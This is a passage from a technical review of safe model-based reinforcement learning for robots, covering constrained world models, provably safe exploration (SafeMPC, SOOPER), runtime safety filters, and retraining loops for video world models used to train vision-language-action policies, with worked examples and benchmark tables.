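| Point robot, few obstacles | 26.9 / 12.0 | 1.5 / 10.3 | 13.3 / 16.0 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 13.7 / 5.2 | 4.8 / 0 | 28.0 / 22.1 |
| Car | 31.3 / 6.6 | 1.0 / 0 | 11.3 / 12.7 |
| Four-legged robot | 19.0 / 1.1 | 0.3 / 0 | 28.6 / 26.0 |

The robots start in a safe place and can avoid all cost by standing still, so a final cost of zero isn't impressive by itself. SafeDreamer's reward of 1.1 with the four-legged robot suggests that it learned to do very little. The comparison also used distance and joint readings instead of images, which gave SafeDreamer its best results.

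The type of input may also explain why SafeDreamer and SPOWL reach different conclusions about whether the model should learn to reconstruct its observations. SafeDreamer's cost didn't fall without reconstruction, but adding reconstruction to SPOWL brought no safety benefit, perhaps because its readings already included the distances to obstacles.

### Costs incurred while learning

SPOWL's four-legged robot finished training with a cost of 0.3 per episode, but it averaged 28.6 per 1,000 steps during training, or about 143,000 over 5 million steps. LAMBDA's training cost was between 17 and 46 per 1,000-step episode, exceeding the limit of 25 on five of the six tasks. The LAMBDA paper describes meeting the limit during learning as an open question, and the SPOWL paper acknowledges that SPOWL may violate safety early in training.

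These violations don't matter if all training takes place in a simulator, but on a real robot they are collisions. The violation counts during training for CAP and SMBPO are therefore more useful to someone who plans to train on hardware. They show that a learned model can greatly reduce violations, but neither method eliminated them on the larger tasks.

### What the cost figures leave out

A limit on expected cost can allow a serious failure if it is rare. Suppose a policy has no cost in 39 of 40 episodes but spends all 1,000 steps of the other one in a danger zone. Its average cost is 25 per episode, so it meets LAMBDA's limit. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both used 10 episodes for each evaluation, which would have a 78% chance of missing this policy's failure.

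If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit below 1 on the expected cost per episode also limits the chance of any unsafe step. An expected cost of 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes can contain one. A limit of 25 provides no such guarantee. Since every unsafe step has the same cost, brushing against a vase counts as much as hitting it at full speed.

The cost function may also leave out a hazard. In the car-racing game, only skidding has a cost, so a car could leave the track without adding to it. The simulated cheetah in SMBPO's tests fails only if its head touches the ground, so damage to its legs doesn't count. Neither a tighter limit nor a more accurate model will help with such hazards.

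A hazard can be in the cost function but missing from the data, like the falls in the shortcut example. The predicted cost is then zero, so the robot won't avoid the hazard however heavily that cost is weighted. CAP's penalty for finite environments would still be large after five crossings, but the ensemble-based penalty it uses for larger problems could fail to reflect the danger.

Even when the data contains accidents, they make up a smaller share as the policy gets safer. Both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer can compensate by giving unsafe examples more weight when training the cost model. If falls happen on 1% of crossings and each one counts ten times, the model learns a risk of about 9%, a cautious overestimate. If the data contains no falls, the predicted risk is still zero, whatever the weight.

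## Keeping the real system safe while the model is still being learned

A model improves only with data from the real system, and collecting that data can cause the accident the model was meant to prevent. In the shortcut example, the robot needs 89 recorded crossings without a fall before the shortcut looks worth the risk. If it falls on 20% of crossings, its first fall will come on the fifth attempt, on average. Safe exploration methods therefore try to learn about risky behaviour from data the agent can collect safely.

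### Expanding from a safe start

Most methods with a safety proof follow the same scheme. The engineer supplies a starting behaviour already known to be safe. The agent keeps a set of models that, with high probability, includes the true environment, and it tries a new behaviour only if that behaviour is safe under every model in the set. New data rules out some of the models, so more behaviours are safe under all the remaining ones.

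Suppose a delivery robot must be able to stop within 2 metres. Its stopping distance is really 0.25v² metres at a speed of v metres per second, but the engineer knows only that 1 m/s is safe and that each extra 1 m/s adds at most 1.5 metres to the stopping distance, up to the robot's top speed of 3 m/s. The robot measures its stopping distance at the highest speed it can prove safe, uses the result to work out the next speed to test, and repeats.

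| Trial | Speed (m/s) | Measured stopping distance (m) | Highest speed now provably safe (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 2.82 |

The true limit is about 2.83 m/s, so three trials bring the robot very close to the limit without exceeding it. Three trials at 1 m/s would also have been safe, but the second and third would have taught the robot nothing. The agent has to look for trials that are both safe and informative.

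All of this depends on the 1.5-metre limit on how much stopping distance can change. Without it, measuring the stopping distance at 1 m/s would give no information about the stopping distance at 1.1 m/s.

### Regions the system can't leave

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method for applying this scheme to a learned dynamics model. It uses a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from all states where v is at most some level c, the system can't leave that set of states and eventually reaches the target. Control engineers call this set a region of attraction. A mechanical system's total energy is often a good candidate for v.

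The engineer starts with a rough physical model, and a Gaussian process learns its errors from data. Together they give a predicted next state μ(x,u) for action u in state x, with an uncertainty σ(x,u). The proof assumes that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true next state is within βσ of the prediction for every state and action at once. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then v at the next state is at most

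v(μ(x,u)) + L_v βσ(x,u).

A computer can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid in which no state is more than a distance τ from a grid point. To cover the states in between, the test at each grid point has to be stricter:

v(μ(x,u)) + L_v βσ(x,u) < v(x) − [L_v L_f(1+L_π) + L_v] τ.

L_f and L_π limit how sharply the dynamics and the policy can change between nearby inputs. If all three constants are 1 and τ is 0.02, the extra margin is 0.06. At a grid point where v is 1, a predicted next value of 0.8 with an uncertainty term of 0.1 passes the test, because their sum, 0.9, is below 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. The same prediction fails if the uncertainty term is 0.2, because the sum is then 1.0.

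In each round, the algorithm improves the policy and finds the largest c for which every grid point in the region passes. It then looks for a state and action where the model is very uncertain but the next state is sure to be inside the region. This action is allowed to raise v because the policy can bring the system back afterwards. The agent takes the action, adds the result to its data and updates the model.

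Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no trial takes the system out of it. After a finite number of measurements, the agent also explores at least as much as an idealised learner that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy. The exploration result holds only for an idealised algorithm, because finding the exact policy with the largest region is intractable.

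They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The rough model had too little mass and no friction, so the policy based on it was safe only close to upright. After 50 measurements, the provably safe region was much larger, and a neural network policy balanced the pendulum better. The pendulum never fell during learning.

The grid makes the method hard to apply to larger systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 grid points, while a robot described by 12 numbers needs 10²⁴. Wendl and colleagues also point out that the method relies on resetting the system by hand at every step.

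### Always keeping a way back

A planner can act safely without a complete map of the safe region if it can prove, before each action, that it has a way back to safety. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues based their SafeMPC method on this principle (*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, 2018). The engineer supplies a small safe region and a backup controller that can keep the system there indefinitely. For a car, the backup controller might drive slowly near the centre of the lane.

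SafeMPC plans T steps ahead. Starting from the known current state, it calculates an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every next state that is plausible under the model. It then uses that ellipsoid to calculate one for the following step, and repeats this through step T. Each ellipsoid allows for the model's uncertainty, the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear, and how much the unknown part of the dynamics can vary inside the previous ellipsoid. With high probability, the real system stays inside all the ellipsoids. Unlike PILCO, SafeMPC doesn't treat the model's errors at different steps as independent.

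A plan qualifies only if every ellipsoid stays within the safety limits and the last one fits inside the safe region. The agent takes the plan's first action, then looks for a new plan. If it can't find one, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The system therefore always has a checked way back to the safe region. Koller and colleagues prove by induction that, with probability at least 1−δ, the system stays safe for as long as it runs.

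Longer plans let the agent explore further from the safe region, but the ellipsoids also grow. Suppose each step multiplies the uncertainty about the state by 1.5 and the model adds another 0.1. The uncertainty is then 0.1 after one step, 0.81 after four and 1.32 after five. If the safe region extends 1 unit from its centre, the longest plan that can end inside it has four steps. SafeMPC reduces this growth by planning corrections as well as actions. If the corrections lower the factor from 1.5 to 0.9, the uncertainty after five steps is 0.41.

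In tests on a simulated pendulum, an agent that started with 25 measurements collected the most useful data when it planned four steps ahead. With one-step plans, it could never get more than a step away from the safe region. With five-step plans, the uncertainty by the end of the plan was so large that the agent explored too cautiously, at least until it had more data.

A short return route may be a poor guide to what the agent should do in the long run. Koller and colleagues therefore also plan a second route for performance, using a less cautious prediction method, and require both routes to begin with the same action. In their tests, the agent gathered more information with the second route than without it at every plan length except one step.

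### From small systems to neural networks

Model-predictive methods of this kind are expensive to run in real time and don't guarantee that the agent will end up with a good policy, according to As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*. Their own method keeps a set of safe policies instead of safe states. For each policy in the set, it considers the highest expected cost under any plausible model. A new policy π qualifies if a policy π′ already in the set satisfies

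(worst-case cost of π′) + D(π,π′) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget and D limits how much extra cost the difference between their actions could cause. If π′ has a worst-case cost of 15 and D is 8, then π qualifies under a budget of 25.

ActSafe ignores the task reward for a fixed number of episodes and runs the safe policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, then maximises reward. It explores first because the best safe policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a purely greedy agent might never collect the data needed to reach it. The proof covers Gaussian processes. A practical version uses a Dreamer-type model to learn from images, and it broke the safety limits much less often than other methods on standard benchmarks. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent may perform very poorly during the first stage. Their method, SOOPER, explores while it learns the task.

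### When SOOPER hands over to the fallback

SOOPER starts with a cautious fallback policy, which the engineer can train in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent then learns a better policy for the same task. Before each action, it estimates how much safety cost would follow if it took that action and then let the fallback policy finish the episode:

Q(s,a) = E[Σ γᵗ(c(sₜ,aₜ) + λσ(sₜ,aₜ))].

The sum follows the model's average prediction, and σ measures the model's epistemic uncertainty. The theory gives a λ large enough to keep this estimate at or above the fallback's expected cost in every plausible model.

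The agent also keeps a running total C of the discounted cost so far. It takes the new policy's action a at step t only if

C + γᵗQ(s,a) < d.

The agent takes a proposed action only if the cost so far, plus the estimated discounted cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy, is within the budget. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 10. If the estimate is 12, the total is 22 and the agent can take the action. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26 and the fallback takes over. The agent doesn't have to show that the new policy would be safe for the whole episode, only that it can take one more action and still switch to the fallback without exceeding the budget.

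This rule alone could leave the agent with a policy that keeps triggering the fallback. SOOPER therefore trains the new policy in simulated episodes that end wherever the fallback would take over. At that point, the simulated agent receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would go on to collect. If one route earns 40 before triggering a fallback that would earn another 30, and a different route earns 90 without triggering it, the policy learns to take the second route because the first is worth at most 70. MOReL's HALT state also ends the useful part of a simulated episode, but its large penalty doesn't depend on how much reward a real fallback would earn.

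The training reward also includes a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. As the agent collects data there, σ shrinks, the cost estimate falls, and the new policy can keep control for longer.

### What the SOOPER theorem guarantees

If its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1−δ that the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. At the start of an episode, the fallback is within the budget by assumption. The new policy acts only after the check shows that the cost so far, plus the cost of the action and of a handover to the fallback, fits within the budget. The expected total therefore stays within the budget whether the fallback takes over at the next step or never does.

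The proof needs five assumptions:

- The randomness in each step is independent Gaussian noise with the same variance.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and the engineer knows limits on how sharply they change.
- The unknown dynamics belong to a class of functions that a Gaussian process can learn, with a known limit on their complexity.
- The fallback policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible before learning starts.
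- The set of plausible models contains the true dynamics throughout learning, with high probability.

A second theorem bounds the total reward lost during learning, compared with always using the best safe policy. This total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The penalty in the safety theorem is very large. The formula is

λ = C̄ × γ/(1−γ) × (1+√n)β/σ_noise,

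where n is the number of values that describe the state, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise, and C̄ is the larger of the highest possible step cost and a constant from the Gaussian process. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 5,940. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add 5.94 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1. With a budget of 25, the agent would hand over to the fallback almost at once until its model became far more accurate.

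### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested a version of SOOPER that builds on MBPO and replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. In five simulated tasks, they trained the fallback with the wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn with the correct ones. They estimated average costs from 128 episodes at a time. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its reward matched or beat every competing method that also met the limit. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images on a cart-and-pole task, and when its fallback was learned only from recorded data.

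Other tests examined the parts of the method separately. When simulated episodes no longer ended at the handover, the agent kept incurring high costs on the cart-and-pole and race car tasks because it never learned to avoid triggering the fallback. In a navigation task with a goal half the original size, a fallback that only braked kept the robot safe, but the agent learned more slowly than with a fallback trained to reach the larger goal. Two versions that trained the new policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. A good fallback therefore gives the agent useful behaviour to build on, as well as keeping it safe.

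The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller ran 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. The fallback policy came from a simulator built on physical equations, and the car then learned from real driving. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the final policy earned about twice the fallback's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

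This is strong evidence that the approach can work on a fast physical system, although five runs can't rule out a rare failure. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so it doesn't rule out a collision in a particular episode. For future work, Wendl and colleagues propose limiting the probability of entering dangerous states and learning without resets between episodes.

### Checking each action at run time

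An engineer can also leave the task policy unchanged and add a separate safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks too dangerous. The same filter can protect a trained policy, a planner or a person controlling a robot remotely. But a filter can make exploration arbitrarily poor, As and colleagues note, because the task policy may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks.

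Many filters use a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A function ℓ(z) gives the safety margin in state z and is negative if the state is a failure. The safety value is the lowest margin the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the next state after action a. If the margins along the safest path are 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.9, the value is −0.2, because good steps can't compensate for a failure. The filter allows the task policy's action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to maximise V takes over.

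Since 2025, researchers have built such filters on latent models that learn from camera images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how model errors can defeat the filter. In one example, a simulated car drove into a dangerous area missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter relying on this prediction would have let the car continue.

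Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and measures how much the networks disagree, after removing the part due to ordinary randomness. If u is this disagreement and ε the alarm threshold, the safety margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ sets the scale. High disagreement makes the margin negative, so the fallback policy learns to stay away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

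Seo and colleagues choose the threshold from held-out trajectories so that false alarms are rare in familiar situations, but this doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones. They tested the filters with 1,000 random starting positions in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
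|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but still failed in a fifth of the trials. Using ordinary ensemble variance reduced failures slightly further, but the robot left many more tasks unfinished.

UNISafe let a human operator playing Jenga with a real robot arm make careful moves, but intervened when the operator's actions put the tower at risk. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with a filter that recognised only known failures.

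### Reacting to prediction errors

UNISafe can miss a danger when all the networks in its ensemble make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained filters for a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement barely changed, and the car crashed with UNISafe on. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble likewise missed a slippery floor, but comparing each prediction with the next observation revealed the change.

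At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value. When recent predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. As errors grow, the radius grows too, and the fallback takes over sooner. In the slippery area, the fallback took over early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

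They also tested four filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed action sequences with each filter under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter prevented most of them. When the model received old camera images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

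The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second. In a simulated task where the arm moved a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often kept the arm stuck in states it classified as unfamiliar, and Cao and Bansal's filter finished more tasks.

Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error can exceed the radius, but it doesn't limit how often the robot can fail. With the settings from the tomato test and a run of 150 steps (10 seconds), the limit is 56% of steps, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. They acknowledge that the method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

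### Limiting the probability of failure

A filter that enforces formal rules is often called a shield. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a rule. The shield allows the task policy's action only if this probability would stay below a small threshold with the backup policy taking over next. The rules can depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can ban entering a lift before its doors have fully opened.

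The risk thresholds for all the steps must add up to no more than the total risk allowed. An overall risk of 5% across 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% per step, which is too small to check by experiment in every state. If the environment's transition probabilities are known, the shield can calculate the risk exactly. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe versions that estimate the risk from data, with or without an environment model. For larger problems they use DreamerV3, and the guarantee then depends on the learned model being correctly calibrated.

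### When the assumptions fail

If the set of plausible models doesn't include the true one, an action can be safe in every model and still cause an accident. No theorem guarantees that a neural network ensemble will include the true model, so SOOPER's practical version could let the robot take the shortcut after five crossings without an accident. Wendl and colleagues found their ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in their tests, but those tests can't show that the estimates will be reliable for a hazard missing from the data.

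Even the Gaussian process experiments departed from the proofs. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious. If the errors at different states were independent and Gaussian, each would exceed two standard deviations in the dangerous direction about 2.3% of the time, and the chance of all 100 errors staying within that limit at 100 states would be only about 10%. Errors at nearby states are usually correlated, so the real chance is higher, but setting β to 2 doesn't provide the theorem's guarantee that the bound holds at all states at once.

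A smoothness constant that is too small can also cause an accident. Suppose the engineer in the stopping example believes that an extra 1 m/s adds at most 0.75 metres to the stopping distance, half the correct limit. After the trial at 1 m/s, the engineer calculates that the robot's top speed of 3 m/s is safe, but the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop from that speed. A constant that is too large slows learning but keeps the robot safe. No finite constant is correct if the behaviour changes abruptly, as it can where dry floor meets ice or when a robot's foot hits the ground.

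The agent needs a fallback that is itself safe. Braking is a reasonable fallback for a slow delivery robot in a corridor, but not for one halfway across a railway line. A walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. The fallback also has to work in the states where it takes over from the new policy, and these may be unlike any it encountered in training. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable safe region and backup controller are hard to find for general systems.

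Delays can make a safe fallback start too late. In the stopping example, the robot needs 1.85 metres to stop from 2.72 m/s. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second later than in the trials, it travels another 0.27 metres and exceeds the 2-metre limit. Wang and colleagues also warn that a delay in carrying out an action may leave a robot too little time to stop.

Some assumptions may matter less in practice. Wendl and colleagues added uniform random disturbances to SOOPER's actions, which broke the assumption of additive Gaussian noise. The disturbances were as large as 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the fallbacks had been trained without them. SOOPER's average cost still stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks.

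The proofs also assume that the environment stays the same. SOOPER's theory keeps only models that agree with all the data collected so far. If a car's tyres wear down, the old measurements can rule out the model that is now correct. Collecting more data then makes the agent more certain of a model that no longer describes the car.

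## Retraining the model as the policy changes

A learned model can go out of date even if the environment doesn't change. The engineer fits the model to data from an old policy and uses it to find a better policy, which then visits states that the old data barely covers. The usual remedy is to repeatedly run the new policy on the real system, add the recorded data to the dataset, refit the model, and train the policy again. This can correct model errors that a penalty or a short rollout only works around, but the system usually has to fail at least once before the model can predict that failure.

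### Why one round of fitting isn't enough

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this shift can hurt performance. They give each policy a mismatch ratio c, the largest factor by which the policy visits any state-action pair more often than that pair appears in the training data. In an earlier example, the old policy spent 1 step in 1,000 in a badly modelled region and the new policy spent 200 in 1,000 there, so the ratio is 200.

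Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ̄ be the model's average total variation error on the training data, and suppose the planner finds the best policy in the model. The chosen policy's real value can then fall short of any other policy's by at most

(c_chosen + c_other) γδ̄/(1−γ)².

No method can avoid c_other, because an agent can't be expected to match a policy that mostly visits states that are rare in the data. The larger problem is c_chosen, because the engineer doesn't know in advance which policy the planner will pick, and optimisation tends to favour one with a high ratio. If the chosen policy visits a state that is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

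### Mixing data from two sources

As a remedy, Ross and Bagnell adapted DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method they had helped develop for imitation learning. In each round, half the new data comes from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution. This distribution should cover the states and actions of a good policy, and can come from a human expert's demonstrations. The engineer then refits the model to all the data collected so far and computes the next policy.

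With enough rounds, the bound for the best policy in the sequence becomes

2c_other γδ̄/(1−γ)²,

where δ̄ is now the average error on the data from each round. The chosen policy's ratio has dropped out. With γ = 0.9, δ̄ = 0.0005, c_chosen = 200 and c_other = 2, the bound for a single fit is 9.1 out of a possible 10, while the bound for the loop is 0.18.

The ratio drops out because half of each round's data comes from running the current policy in the real environment. If the model overestimates how well that policy performs, the error appears in the new data and the next fit has to account for it. Ross and Bagnell use a fitting procedure whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, so the model can't keep overestimating one policy after another.

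The proof doesn't require any model to be exactly right, but some model of the chosen type must fit the combined data well. If none does, the error will stay high, and the engineer can tell that a better type of model is needed. If the model is fit only once, however, its training error can be low even when the policy fails.

The exploration data must also keep its share of the total as new data is added. Suppose an engineer collects 100 expert trips once and then adds 100 trips from the current policy in each of 50 rounds. The expert trips are then about 2% of the data, so an error of 0.5 on them adds only 0.01 to the model's average error. If they made up half the data, the same error would add 0.25. When the expert trips are such a small share, a model too simple to fit everything will fit them poorly, and the planner may never rediscover the expert's route.

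Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter, with 21 numbers describing its state, that had to hover and to circle a point with its nose facing inward. The loop outperformed fitting the model once with each of three sources of exploration data. In the hovering tests, it eventually performed well with all three, while fitting once did so with only one. An older version of the loop, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off.

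The guarantee also requires a planner that finds a near-optimal policy for each model, and such planners are rare in complex problems. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that the loop can perform poorly with a weaker planner. Vemula and colleagues later proved tighter bounds for two related algorithms that need less computation to find each policy.

### Each correction costs a failure

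In the shortcut example, the model predicts no falls because its data contains five crossings without one, so the robot takes the shortcut. If the robot falls on its fifth new crossing, the data then contains one fall in ten crossings. Retraining lowers the shortcut's estimated value from 10 to 4, and the robot returns to the safe route. This corrects the error that the policy exploited, but only because the robot fell.

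With 20 such shortcuts, an average of 6.6 have no recorded fall in their first five crossings. The robot will try each of these in turn and abandon it after a fall, so it falls six or seven times before it settles on the safe route. Refitting the model more often wouldn't prevent this, because the data doesn't show that a shortcut is dangerous until a fall occurs there. The safe exploration methods in the previous section are meant to limit the harm from such trials.

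If the current policy supplies all the new data, the loop also corrects underestimates of risk but not overestimates. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% risk of a fall, but the robot fell in one of its five recorded crossings. The model values the shortcut at −2, so the robot never goes back and the estimate never improves. Data from an expert who uses the shortcut would correct the estimate.

### A video model as a simulator

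Since 2025, robotics researchers have applied the loop to vision-language-action policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. These policies usually learn by copying human demonstrations, so they often fail after a small mistake that the demonstrations didn't include. Reinforcement learning could teach them to recover, but it would take too many trials on a physical robot.

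*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physical trials with generated video. Its model takes the last four camera frames and the policy's next eight actions, and generates the eight frames that should follow. The policy then chooses eight more actions based on the generated frames. Repeating this produces a video of a complete attempt, which a separate classifier labels a success or a failure.

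The policy learns from groups of attempts that start from the same real image. Each attempt gets a reward R of 1 or 0, and the size of the policy update depends on the attempt's advantage,

A = (R − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Actions in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. This method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers also use to train language models.

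Zhu and colleagues first trained the video model on a large public collection of robot recordings. Because these recordings mostly show successes, they then had the starting policy attempt each task and fine-tuned the model on those attempts, including the failures. They report that without this step, the model simulated failures inaccurately. The step is in effect one round of the loop, carried out before the policy begins to change.

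Across four simulated tasks, 128 recorded attempts per task raised average success from 33.6% to 47.1%, and 1,280 raised it to 57.6%. Running GRPO directly in the task simulator with the same numbers of attempts gave average success rates of 33.2% and 37.1%. On a real robot that had to fit a square onto a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance, success rose from 53% to 70%. The policy also learned to lift a jammed square and realign it, which the demonstrations never showed.

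In another test, Zhu and colleagues repeated the cycle on a block-stacking task, collecting 128 new attempts with each improved policy. Performance kept rising.

### When an imagined success is a real failure

A video model can show a gripper closing on a cup and lifting it when the same actions would miss the real cup by a few millimetres. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. The classifier can't correct them because its only input is the generated frames. Zhu and colleagues' classifier was very accurate, but even a perfect classifier would label this video a success.

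The classifier can also add errors. It slides an eight-frame window along the video and reports success if any window scores above a threshold. A 300-frame video has 293 windows, and a false alarm in any one of them is enough to reward a failed attempt.

GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, including false ones. Suppose all eight attempts in a group would really fail, but the model wrongly predicts that one succeeds. That attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so the false success has about seven times as much weight in the policy update as any single failure. WMPO also discards groups in which every attempt has the same outcome. If the policy can't yet do a task at all, it can therefore learn that task only from groups that contain a false success.

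A model that is usually right can still produce many false successes when the policy is weak. Suppose a policy succeeds in 13.3% of real attempts, and the model predicts the correct outcome for 90% of successes and 90% of failures. About 21% of the policy's imagined attempts will succeed, and about 42% of those successes will be false.

### WoVR

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to address these false successes. Its video model always receives the first real frame of the attempt alongside the most recent frames, which keeps objects and the background from drifting over hundreds of generated frames. The method also changes where rollouts start and refits the model once during training.

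Many failures happen at one critical moment, such as when the gripper closes. A rollout from the beginning of the task reaches that moment only after many predictions, and by then compounding error may have shifted the cup's predicted position. WoVR therefore starts some rollouts from real recorded frames just before the point where the starting policy tends to fail. The engineer chooses this point once for each task.

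Jiang and colleagues fit the first video model to 1,500 real attempts by the starting policy. They train the policy inside this model, let the improved policy make 1,000 more real attempts, and refine the model on those. They then continue training the policy in the refined model.

They tested WoVR on LIBERO, the set of simulated manipulation tasks described earlier, so the "real" attempts took place in the LIBERO simulator. The starting policy had been trained on one demonstration of each task, and every method was limited to 2,500 attempts for each group of ten tasks. The table shows success rates as percentages.

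| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO in the LIBERO simulator | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

On the long tasks, WMPO did not improve on the starting policy. WoVR more than doubled the starting policy's success rate but still failed in almost two-thirds of attempts. When the starting policy was trained on the full set of demonstrations, it succeeded 88.1% of the time, and WoVR raised that to 96.0%.

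On a physical Franka arm, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. Most of WoVR's advantage came from picking up a banana, where it reached 86.7% and WMPO 56.7%. On opening a drawer, WoVR reached 63.3% and WMPO 60.0%. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, success rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. Each single-task figure comes from 30 trials, so small differences may be due to chance. The trials measured only task success, so a robot that knocked something over but still finished the task would count as successful.

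### What each part of WoVR contributes

Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured average success on the Spatial and Object tasks.

| Version | Attempts used to fit the model | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 50.0 |
| No refit | 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8 |
| No refit, more old data | 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5 |
| Refit, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 79.7 |
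| Full method | 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5 |

Training in the first model, before any refit, produced 25.8 points of the total 32.5-point gain. Refitting on another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while refitting on 1,000 attempts by the improved policy added 6.7, a difference of 5 points for the same amount of data. Starting rollouts at critical moments added 2.8 points, also for the same amount of data.

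WMPO averaged 66.6% on the same two groups of tasks, 10.9 points below the version of WoVR with 2,500 old attempts and no refit. Much of WoVR's lead over WMPO therefore came from its better video model and its choice of starting points. The refit contributed less, at least over one round on short tasks.

The training curves are more direct evidence of exploitation. Before the refit, success in the video model could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. After the refit, the two agreed better. An engineer who tracked only success in the video model could have missed the problem.

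### Learning from near misses

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that video models are especially unreliable at predicting near misses. When a small error in the actions made a robot miss an object, existing models often generated a successful grasp anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore deliberately recorded near misses, collecting about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task, and trained the video model to predict the reward as well as the frames.

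With near misses in the training data, the generated video showed the correct outcome 92% and 90% of the time on two LIBERO tasks and 90% of the time on a real-world one. Without near misses, the rates were only 60%, 66% and 54%. Removing reward prediction also lowered the rates, to 68%, 70% and 80%.

World-VLA-Loop ran two rounds of refitting and policy training on a real robot, with 30 trials for each figure.

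| Task | Starting policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

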